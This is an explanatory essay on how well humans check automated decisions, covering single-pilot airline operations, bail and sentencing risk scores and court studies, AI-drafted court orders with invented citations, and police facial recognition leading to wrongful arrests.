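In one of the simulator experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone. Pilots also reported boredom, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

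People think less clearly just after waking, an effect called sleep inertia that earlier research suggests can last up to 35 minutes. The resting pilot should therefore not fly or make decisions during that time, but a colleague with an emergency would want help immediately. Most participants found the waiting period hard to respect, and several called it unrealistic, especially if the captain had just woken. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand what is happening and put on a mask.

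Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one of them had just been resting, so the experiment did not find that sleep inertia made them perform worse. But few pilots took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, so the hardest part of the handover was over.

Airline pilots constantly check each other's actions, and a pilot flying alone loses that check. During a simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected this only when the second pilot came back and they worked through the decision together. This single case doesn't show how often such mistakes would happen, and a second pilot doesn't always help, as Air France 447 showed. Still, Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace the check for all tasks, and a pilot who checks her own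 work may make the same mistake again.

The lone pilot also can't leave her seat. On average, healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet visits, less than the 150 minutes in the experiment. If she has to leave before her colleague is fully awake, nobody fit to fly is at the controls.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that "an equivalent level of safety" could not currently be demonstrated for eMCO. They did not find that eMCO is more dangerous. Manufacturers had not shared details of the systems they planned to use to detect incapacitation or support briefings between pilots, so the researchers could not judge whether these would work. EASA also notes that the study took today's cockpits as its reference. But those who want to remove a safeguard have to show that its replacement works, and they have not yet done so.

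### One pilot for the whole flight

A single-pilot airliner has no second pilot resting in the back, so it needs another way to keep the flight safe if it loses its pilot. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck describe several arrangements in their earlier report. Airlines could fly existing aircraft with one pilot, as owners of some small jets do, but regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft. A flight attendant trained as a reserve pilot would have to stay in practice. A pilot on the ground could help by radio, but one for each flight would save nothing, and one for several flights would spend most of the time bored and then face a sudden emergency. Both ground arrangements would depend on a link that attackers might jam.

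The remaining option is automation that would notice almost instantly if the pilot became incapacitated near the ground, and could then complete or abandon a take-off, choose an airport and land. An aircraft that can do all this hardly needs a pilot on a normal day. The report says the pilot's remaining value would lie in decisions about unforeseen events, which could arise at any moment after hours of monitoring. This is a very clear example of Bainbridge's irony.

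The report also cites American accident data from 1980 to 1989. In charter and similar flights, 32 cases of pilot incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. On scheduled airlines there were 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. The comparison probably exaggerates the danger of flying with one pilot, because a lone pilot who fell ill but still landed would not appear in accident records. The data also predate emergency autoland. Even so, 51 recoveries in 51 cases would be hard for any machine to match.

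### Manufacturers, airlines and unions

AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*, citing Reuters, reported that Airbus and Dassault Aviation wanted single-pilot flying only during cruise, by pilots who met higher standards of health and experience. The second pilot could sleep in a rest area instead of dozing in the cockpit, and some long flights could carry two pilots instead of three or four. Michael O'Leary, the head of Ryanair, would like to go further and have one pilot fly the airline's Boeing 737s, according to FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*.

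The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, told FLYER that the push for eMCO is commercial and does not address any gap in safety. It wants new cockpit technology to complement two pilots rather than replace one. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, welcomed the study but admitted that it is "not a final verdict", according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. Both sides have a financial interest, since pilots have jobs to protect.

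The commercial case for extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) is less certain than either side implies. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators also lengthened pilots' permitted duty hours, and found no sign that regulators planned to. Without that change, airlines would pay for new equipment and training and still need the extra pilots on their longest flights.

Both sides can also use the evidence on fatigue. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) reports that 76.8% of 7,200 European pilots surveyed said they had experienced at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. The association published the survey, and tired pilots may have been more likely to respond. A manufacturer could cite the result as a reason to give pilots a proper bed. But if microsleeps are anywhere near that common,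 a pilot flying alone will sometimes nod off. The study could not determine whether eMCO would leave pilots better rested overall.

The subject was sensitive enough to affect the research. Ferraiuolo (2025) writes in *Final report on stakeholder engagement* that the project consulted Airbus, Dassault, Embraer and pilots' federations, but stopped promoting its website at EASA's request and avoided public conferences.

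Goytia (2025) reports in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that EASA had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 before the study came out. The agency now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the pilots' alertness, and to prove its benefits on flights with two pilots first. This order is sensible because a system that fails to notice a sleeping pilot does little harm while another pilot is there. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects that without regulators' support, advanced projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly may remain at the research stage for years.

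The US Federal Aviation Administration has ended an exemption that for 40 years let one pilot fly Cessna Citation 500-series jets certified for two pilots. The change affects about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). It took effect on 29 September 2026 and does not apply to newer jets designed and certified for one pilot.

### Aviation's levels of AI

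TCAS, MCAS and the autopilot follow rules that engineers wrote. Systems that learn from data are harder to check because nobody can fully describe their behaviour beforehand. EASA (2026) classifies these learning systems by their relationship with the person using them.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Does not interact with it directly |
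| 1: assistance | Supports the person's analysis or decision | Decides |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically | Oversees it |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | May be elsewhere, or absent |

Level 1 is decision support, and level 2 mostly puts a human on the loop. The levels describe what the machine does, which doesn't always determine who makes the final decision. If TCAS were an AI system, it would look like level 1 because it only gives advice, but the pilot has to follow that advice.

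Pilots' organisations want AI to offer options rather than directives and to let pilots override it at all times (African Pilot, 2026). This suits a choice between diversion airports, where the crew have several minutes and know things that the software may not. Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in a competition that EASA held in September 2026, is meant for such decisions. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as a system that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Offering options would be a poor way to prevent a collision, because both crews could choose to descend.

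The rules are still at an early stage. In November 2025 EASA proposed general standards for AI in aviation, covering assurance, human factors and ethics, in response to the EU's AI Act. The standards apply to levels 1 and 2 (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported in September that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular fields of aviation. For level 3 there is only draft guidance, which EASA (2026) released in June for comment until 12 August.

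EASA accepts that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and asks whether the person's assigned role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. Boeing's assumptions about MCAS warranted the same question. But EASA also suggests that AI tools used by approved aviation organisations may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. This gives companies a reason to claim that their staff check everything. Given the experiments on automation bias, including the early ones with pilots, a regulator should ask for evidence of how many planted errors those staff catch.

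## Courtrooms

Bail judges are harder to test than airline crews. An airline can plant a fault in a simulator and count how many crews catch it, because experts can agree beforehand on what the crew should do. But nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. American researchers have still found ways to measure how well judges override risk scores, and their results differ sharply from place to place.

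### From arrest record to outcome

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes how bail works in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city. After an arrest, software adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age, earlier convictions and pending charges. One total measures the risk that the defendant will miss court, and another measures the risk that police will arrest him again before the case ends. The software converts each total into a risk score from 1 to 6. It recommends detention whenever the score for new arrests is 6, and otherwise recommends release, sometimes with regular check-ins.

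In one sample report, a defendant scored 4 for new arrests and 5 for missed court dates, which led to a recommendation of release with in-person check-ins. The report also showed that the defendant was homeless, faced a charge of endangering the welfare of children, and was already on release for similar charges. A pretrial officer had recommended overriding the algorithm. A judge who agreed with the officer might be using information the software had missed, such as the details of the charge. She might also be counting the defendant's pretrial release twice, because the software already takes it into account.

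Judges in this city usually decide from the report before the hearing. The defendant then appears by video from the jail, generally for less than five minutes, and the prosecutor is almost never present. The judge can release him with or without conditions, set money bail, or detain him. If he gets out, court records later show whether he missed a hearing or police arrested him again, but there is no such outcome to record for a defendant who stays in jail.

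### Estimating what detained people would have done

Statisticians call this gap the selective labels problem. The simplest workaround is to assume that people in jail would have behaved like released people with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, that this assumption can fail because judges see things that are not in the data. A person whom a judge detained despite a low score may therefore have been more dangerous than the score implied.

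Angelova and her co-authors instead used the fact that the city assigned judges to defendants by shift. Judges working at comparable times saw similar defendants, but some released many more of them than others. If a judge released everybody whose score was below a certain cut-off, those defendants' later conduct would show what would happen if the algorithm released the same people. Few judges do exactly that, but many come close. For defendants below the cut-off, the researchers therefore plotted the share each judge released against the share of those released who then missed court or were arrested, and extended the line to 100% release.

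Repeating this for different cut-offs gave them the algorithm's misconduct rate at a wide range of release rates, so they could compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. A lenient judge may override the algorithm simply because she would accept more risk, and this comparison does not count that against her.

Another solution is to choose at random which cases come with a score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows why this works even though nobody sees what detained people would have done if released. Suppose two randomly chosen groups of 1,000 defendants each contain about the same unknown number of people who would behave if released without having to pay. Judges who see the score release 620 of these people without payment, and judges who don't see it release 600. The unknown number cancels out when one group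 is subtracted from the other, so the judges with the score must have demanded money unnecessarily from about 20 fewer people.

### Judges against the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by picking at random whom to release. A more sophisticated algorithm would have beaten 95% of them.

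Of the defendants who were released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimated that this rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone, which shows that the judges were poor at choosing whom to detain. Releasing everyone would probably still have increased the total number who committed misconduct. Since 83% of defendants were released, about 13 in every 100 of all defendants committed misconduct, compared with about 15 in 100 if all had been free.

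The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, though the true share could be anywhere from almost none to about 20%. Some difference in skill does seem real, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. Angelova and colleagues kept both the 90% and the 10% in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

To see what distinguished the better judges, the researchers separated those who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm from everyone else. The remaining judges beat the algorithm by 1.5 points on average, although some of them probably did not beat it. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar scores, and they treated the facts it used in much the same way. Counting a judge's overrides would therefore not show whether the judge made good decisions.

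The stronger and weaker judges differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, although that accusation did predict misconduct. They set money bail more often, while the stronger judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with a victim.

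Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released unrelated defendants 5.6 percentage points less often over the next four shifts. The stronger judges did not significantly change their decisions.

Years of experience, a law degree and political affiliation made no significant difference. Former police officers were less likely to be stronger judges. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger ones gave more to mental health, substance abuse and money.

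These results are strong evidence against letting bail judges override a score whenever they like, but weaker evidence against holding hearings, because the judges usually decided before the defendant had said anything. A judge who heard both sides might learn more than these judges did from a report.

### Two trials of one risk score

Results differed in Dane County, Wisconsin, which held live hearings with lawyers. Between mid-2017 and the end of 2019, the court official deciding bail received the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen half of the hearings. This widely used American tool uses age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, and flags a raised risk of violence. Local rules then turn the scores into a recommendation.

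*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), which reported the final results, found that the tool moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For people with a score of 5 for new crime, for example, officials allowed release without payment in 45% of cases when they had the tool and 58% when they didn't. But the rate of new offences did not change significantly (28% of cases with the tool and 27% without), and neither did missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), had found hints that the tool made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

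The county did not wait for these results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that officials would get the tool in all eligible cases from January 2020, four years before the final summary. The tool may have mattered most when officials were undecided. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a hearing where the prosecution wanted $300 and the defence wanted release without payment. The official said the decision was close and followed the tool, which favoured release.

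Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data on 1,891 Dane County cases to estimate what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. It would have required cash bail unnecessarily from more people than the human decision-makers did, especially non-white defendants. Decisions by the language model Llama 3, given the same facts, were also too harsh.

This result seems to contradict the finding that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm partly because the two studies addressed different questions. Angelova and her co-authors set the algorithm to release the same share of defendants as each judge, so it could not do worse just by being too strict. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations without adjusting them. The algorithms also differed in quality. In the mid-Atlantic city, the scores predicted misconduct almost as well as a more sophisticated model, whereas in Dane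 County people with very different scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The Dane County officials may also have learned something useful at their hearings.

In Utah, judges were harsher than the same tool. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges decided from paper files without hearing from anyone. Judges demanded money from about 80% of the people for whom the tool would recommend release without payment when they decided without it, and from about 72% when they had it. The scoring formula is the same everywhere, but each place has its own rules for turning scores into recommendations and its own habits for setting bail.

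### Recommendations and blame

A recommendation can change decisions even when it contains no new information. In June 2011, a new Kentucky law recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Judges already knew each defendant's risk level, and the method of calculating it stayed the same. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared these defendants with high-risk ones, who got no recommendation, and found that lenient decisions for the low- and moderate-risk group rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, a relative increase of about 50%.

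Albright thinks the recommendation gave judges some protection from blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature, while one who rejected it is blamed alone. She cites a case in Milwaukee in which a man released on low bail killed six people and critics complained that the bail was inconsistent with his risk assessment. Because the Kentucky recommendation came with a new law, some of its effect may have come from the legislature's authority. But judges acted differently on information they already had, and her theory still explains that better than a change in their predictions does.

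The recommendation also widened racial gaps. Judges in areas with more Black defendants followed it less often, so white defendants benefited more than Black defendants with the same scores.

Following risk assessment tools more closely might reduce such gaps. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a RAND study (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), found that judges who often followed recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as those who rarely did. Reoffending did not differ between the defendants assigned to the two groups of judges, and racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the tool more. The study counted everyone assigned to a judge, including those the judge jailed, which avoids part of the selective labels problem. However, the judges chose how often to follow the tool, so forcing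 a reluctant judge to follow it might not have the same effect.

Many judges hardly use these tools. For a 2023 paper, Dasha Pruss interviewed judges and other court professionals in Pennsylvania and found that judges largely ignored a sentencing tool, partly because they thought it unhelpful or barely knew of it.

Such habits help explain why risk tools have had, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. The tools are also only moderately accurate. Given a randomly chosen person who will misbehave and another who won't, typical pretrial tools give the first a higher score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

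The review finds no sign that judges rely too much on these tools. This suggests that judges aren't simply deferring to them, but they could still be accepting some bad recommendations while rejecting many good ones, as the professionals in the European hiring and lending experiment did.

### Prediction is only part of judging

Defenders of judicial discretion object that judges do more than predict misconduct. A judge who departs from a risk score may be pursuing another legitimate aim, in which case a later arrest would not prove her wrong.

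This is a weak defence of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, because the law there told them to release most people and to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether judges cared more about violent crime than missed hearings, or more about racial fairness than accuracy, and neither preference explained the results. A judge who jails somebody for having no telephone is making a poor prediction about misconduct.

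But even bail decisions involve more than ranking people by risk, because somebody must also judge whether cash bail would prevent the harm. Imai and colleagues distinguish people who would behave with or without cash bail, people it would stop from offending, people it would make worse, and people who would offend either way. A conventional risk score estimates only what would happen without cash bail, so it can give the same high number to someone bail would deter and someone it would not.

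In Dane County, Griffin and colleagues estimated that bail could deter only about 5% of defendants. If that is right, even a perfect prediction of who would misbehave could do little good there. Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that would account for what each decision would change and how much each result matters. They have not built one for courts to use, and someone would still have to choose its values.

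The objection to judging overrides of risk scores by reoffending alone is much stronger in sentencing, because a sentence may also aim to punish someone in proportion to his guilt, deter others or express public condemnation. These aims can conflict with prediction. Young offenders, for example, are more likely to reoffend, but many judges consider them less to blame. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than his risk score suggests may have predicted his behaviour correctly, so researchers can't treat every override that precedes a new crime as an error.

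Courts also shouldn't treat every override as wise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's study of a Virginia sentencing tool. Judges who departed from its advice were more lenient towards some groups, but gave Black defendants longer sentences. A judge can defend leniency towards the young by arguing that they are less to blame, but she can't defend a racial penalty that way. The study also estimated that always following the tool would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. Whether to accept that trade-off is a political and moral choice.

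### State v. Loomis

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered how far a sentencing judge may use a risk score. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included high risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker keeps the formula secret, and the judge mentioned them when sending him to prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a secret formula, that using it meant judging him by what other people had done, and that it wrongly included his sex as a factor.

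The court upheld his sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone could live safely under supervision, and what conditions to impose. It barred them from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating it as decisive on whether supervision would be safe. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

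The court required presentence reports to include warnings to judges that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about how the tool classifies minority offenders. The reports must also state that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that its owners need to keep updating it.

These limits prevent a judge from openly using a score to determine a sentence, but they are hard to enforce. A judge who has seen a high score may give more weight to an old conviction and then cite only the conviction. Experiments on automation bias also give little reason to expect a general warning to change many decisions. It would be safer to use cognitive forcing, in which the judge records a provisional sentence before seeing the score. The record would at least show whether the score had changed her decision.

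### Language models as judges

A risk score predicts one kind of event, while a language model can read a whole file, apply the law and write a judgment. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran compared GPT-4o with human judges, using an earlier experiment in which 31 American federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experimenters had varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether precedent supported the conviction.

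The human judges responded to sympathy but hardly to precedent, and the model did the reverse. Law students had behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt the model to decide more like the judges. In a follow-up on a different legal problem, they found that the newer GPT-5 also applied the rules much more consistently than judges did.

The experiment cannot show whether experienced judges have learned when to stretch a rule or have picked up bad habits that students have not yet acquired. Some people would take the result as an argument for the machine, since a defendant's likeability should not determine his guilt and a litigant has good reason to want a judge who follows precedent. But following a rule rigidly is good only when the rule gives a just result. The experiment also gave everyone a tidy set of materials, whereas a trial judge must decide whom to believe.

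Arbitration bodies have gone further than courts, because the parties can agree to the procedure. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties who want a decision based on documents alone. The system analyses the claims and evidence and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator must review and can change before it takes effect. A court in Shenzhen, China, introduced a system in 2024 that drafts judgments for judges to check. In both cases, the quality of the decisions depends partly on whether the arbitrator or judge reads the documents or only the draft.

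### AI errors in court orders

Judges have already issued AI-assisted drafts without catching serious errors. In July 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out such errors. Neals's opinion contained invented quotations and misdescribed earlier cases. Wingate's order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law in dispute. The judges later told a senator that an intern had used ChatGPT on Neals's opinion, that a law clerk had used Perplexity on Wingate's order, and that both drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

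In Georgia, a trial judge signed an order, drafted by the winning side's lawyer, that relied on nonexistent cases. An appeals court threw the order out in 2025. Checking every citation would have prevented the mistake, but a rule about judges' own use of chatbots would not have, since the judge may never have used AI herself.

False citations are among the easier errors to find, because a lawyer can look up a case in minutes. It is harder to notice when a model leaves an important sentence out of its summary of a witness's evidence, because everything in the summary may still be true and the judge would have to return to the transcript to find the omission.

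### Guidance for judges

Courts have responded with rules that differ mainly in how much AI may contribute to a judgment. Senior judges in England and Wales issued guidance in 2023 and revised it twice in 2025. American federal courts received interim guidance in July 2025, which leaves individual courts to write their own policies. China's Supreme People's Court published its opinion on AI in December 2022. The Supreme Court of New South Wales in Australia issued guidelines for its judges in 2024.

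| Place | What judges should not do | What they may do | Must they disclose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Put confidential material into public chatbots; rely on AI for legal analysis or unchecked research | Summarise texts and do administrative work, while taking personal responsibility | Not generally |
| United States, federal courts | Delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding cases | Use and test AI, if they check the output | They should consider whether to |
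| China | Let AI decide in a judge's place | Use AI to find similar cases, review evidence and help draft documents, as a reference only | No general duty to tell the parties |
| New South Wales | Use generative AI to write reasons, analyse evidence, or edit a draft judgment | Use it cautiously for secondary legal research | No general duty |

China's policy gives AI the largest role in preparing a decision, though it reserves the decision itself for the judge. The New South Wales guidelines bar any use of generative AI on the evidence or the reasons for judgment. This takes judges some extra time, but it avoids the risk that a judge will formally decide a case after reading only a machine's account of it.

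None of these policies requires judges to tell the parties every time they use AI. Christopher McNall, an English tax tribunal judge, voluntarily disclosed in 2025 that he had used an AI tool to summarise documents and had checked its work. There is little point in disclosing a spelling check, but if the losing side knows that a judge used an AI summary of the evidence, it can compare the summary with the record and tell an appeal court what is missing.

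## Police command centres

Police use several kinds of facial recognition, including live systems that look for wanted people in a crowd and retrospective searches that try to identify a face in a photograph. In both, an officer is supposed to decide whether to stop or arrest anyone. Someone police stop because a camera mistook him for a wanted man has only his word and any identification he is carrying, whereas a party who loses in court can check a judge's AI summary against the record and appeal.

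### From the camera to the street

Live facial recognition starts with a watchlist of photographs of people the police want to find. A camera, often on a van, films passers-by. Software converts each face into a set of numbers and scores its similarity to every face on the watchlist. If a score passes a threshold the police have set, the software alerts an operator, who compares the two pictures. If she thinks they show the same person, a nearby officer approaches him, asks who he is, and decides whether to arrest him. According to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*, police say they immediately delete the data on faces that match nobody.

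A human is therefore in the loop twice before an arrest. Most mistaken stops should end as soon as the person proves who they are, though that can take a while. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) describes how officers in London questioned Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, for more than 20 minutes and made him show identification. Thompson and the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch took the Metropolitan Police to the High Court, which heard the case in January 2026.

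### How many alerts are right

Suppose a camera scans 100,000 faces, recognises 90% of the wanted people among them, and raises one false alert for every 10,000 other faces. It will raise about ten false alerts however few wanted people there are, but the number of correct alerts depends on how many pass the camera.

Suppose also that the operator rejects half of the false alerts and one in twenty of the correct ones, like the reviewer in the earlier worked example.

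| Wanted people in the crowd | Right alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right | Right after the operator's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 10 | 64% | 77% |
| 2 | 1.8 on average | 10 | 15% | 25% |

With 20 wanted people present, 18 of the 28 alerts are right. With two present, only about 15% are right, even though the software is equally accurate. Even after the operator checks the alerts, about three in four of the people officers approach would be the wrong person. To judge how much to trust an alert, an operator needs to know roughly how many wanted people are likely to pass, as well as how accurate the software is. This is a reason to put cameras where police have grounds to expect wanted people.

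Operators caught about half of the false alerts in early London trials. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's test deployments and reported in 2019 that the system had raised 42 alerts. Operators rejected 16 of them. Officers lost four people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 had been misidentified. If all the rejected alerts were false, the operators caught 16 of 30 known errors.

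The software has improved greatly since then. By its own count, the Metropolitan Police had ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, or about one in 300,000. At that rate, the camera in the example would raise a false alert on only one deployment in three, and about 84% of its alerts would be right even with only two wanted people present. Lowering the threshold would find more wanted people but also flag more innocent ones.

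### How an alert changes what officers notice

An officer on patrol usually becomes suspicious because of something a person does. After an alert, she learns that somebody may be wanted and then watches what he does. If he turns away from the cameras, she may think he is trying to escape, but people also avoid cameras for other reasons. Wilding once pulled his T-shirt over his face as he passed a police van because he objected to an identity check. Nobody stopped him, but officers might have interpreted the same movement differently after an alert.

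Fussey, Bethan Davies and Martin Innes studied this effect during trials in London and South Wales, and argued in a 2021 article in the *British Journal of Criminology* that alerts prime officers to suspect whoever the software picks out. The officers keep their discretion, but the software has already influenced how they use it. Fussey and Murray had also noticed a presumption in favour of stopping people after an alert. The fieldwork covered early systems and can't be used to estimate how often alerts lead officers to make stops they would otherwise have thought unjustified. But it is a reason not to count the operator and the street officer as two independent checks, because both start from the same suggestion.

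### Searching the custody photographs

A retrospective search starts with a picture of an unknown suspect, such as one from a security camera or a doorbell. *Police use of facial recognition*, a British government guide, explains that investigators send the picture to a trained user, who compares it with custody photographs (pictures police take of people they arrest) on the Police National Database. The software returns a list of possible matches.

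A facial recognition search lists the closest faces on file, which may not include the culprit's. If police have never photographed him, every name on the list is wrong, and nothing in the list will show this. A larger database is more likely to include him, but it also contains more lookalikes. Britain's database holds about 19 million custody photographs. Even if only one innocent face in a million looked enough like the culprit to pass the match threshold, a search would return about 19 innocent faces.

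Checking such a list is hard. In 2015 the psychologist David White and colleagues tested people on lists that passport software had produced. Participants made errors more than half the time with adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners scored 20 percentage points higher. The software had already removed the faces that were easy to rule out, so those left were unusually difficult to tell apart.

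An investigator who agrees that the top candidate resembles the suspect adds very little evidence, because the software chose him for that resemblance. To find out whether he is the culprit, she needs evidence that doesn't depend on his face, such as a fingerprint, a phone record or stolen goods in his home.

Searches of the British database also produce more false matches for some groups than others. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that tests for the Home Office found false-positive rates, at certain settings, of 5.5% for black faces, 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for white faces. Police had known about the problem since 2024. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, national police leaders raised the match threshold that November, which reduced both false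 and successful matches, then lowered it again the same month after forces complained.

According to Wilding, the forces argued that the bias posed little risk because people would make the final decision about arrests. They relied on officers to catch the extra errors without measuring how many errors officers catch.

### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, was working at his parents' home in Southampton on 7 January 2026 when police came to the door. Thames Valley Police suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, at least 80 miles away, which he had never visited. Several people could have prevented the arrest or ended it sooner.

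His photograph was on file because police had arrested him in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out. They released him without charge but kept the picture. A judge had ruled in 2012 that keeping photographs of people released without charge was unlawful, so a proper review of the database might have removed his.

Investigators then compared his photograph with the security footage. Choudhury says the suspect looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard, and shared little with him except curly hair. The officers nevertheless decided the two men matched. Thames Valley Police later cited that judgement to defend the arrest. White's *Mistaken arrest victim says police were laughing* quotes the force as saying that facial recognition had provided intelligence but "did not determine the arrest".

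Police should next have looked for corroboration. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026), written by his solicitor, points out that national guidance treats matches as investigative leads only. Choudhury had no convictions and lived far from the burglary, and the photograph of him was more than four years old. These facts didn't prove him innocent, but they were reason enough to look for other evidence before arresting him.

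The arresting officers came from a different force, Hampshire. Choudhury offered them evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but they took him to a police station anyway. He says officers there laughed when he asked whether he looked like the suspect. He still spent nearly ten hours in custody, waiting for Thames Valley officers to interview him. They told him they knew he was the wrong man once they had compared the pictures, and he went home at about 2 a.m.

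The last check caught the mistake, and it only required somebody to look at two pictures and the man's face. The Hampshire officers could apparently see the mistake too, but they were holding him for another force and left the decision to that force.

Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. The force told Choudhury that bias in the technology may have contributed, yet an officer saw no need to raise the case as a lesson for the wider organisation. Police also took a second photograph of him, and he fears it will produce more false matches.

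### The arrest of Angela Lipps

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. In April and May 2025, a woman had used stolen identities and fake identity cards to withdraw money from banks around Fargo. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from one fake card through Clearview AI's software, which returned a picture of Lipps from social media.

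The software may have matched that photograph correctly. But a thief can put somebody else's picture on a fake card, so a correct match would not show who had stood at the bank counter. Nobody checked with West Fargo which pictures it had used. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports that Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, admitted that his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched pictures from the banks' cameras.

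Most of this account comes from Lipps's lawsuit, and no court has yet ruled on it. She alleges that West Fargo police had the same lead and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Fargo detective Lucas Heck sought a warrant anyway. Lipps says he did not check bank records that would have placed her in Tennessee and overlooked visible differences, including a tattoo on her neck. An American arrest warrant needs approval from a judge or magistrate, who relies on what the police include in the application. According to the lawsuit, the police presented the match as a positive identification.

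US marshals arrested the woman at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting. She says she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail and nobody interviewed her. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that for part of this time she was also held over probation violations in an unrelated case, so the facial-recognition match may not account for all her time in jail. After officers took her to North Dakota, her lawyer produced the bank records, and prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December. By then she had lost her home and her car.

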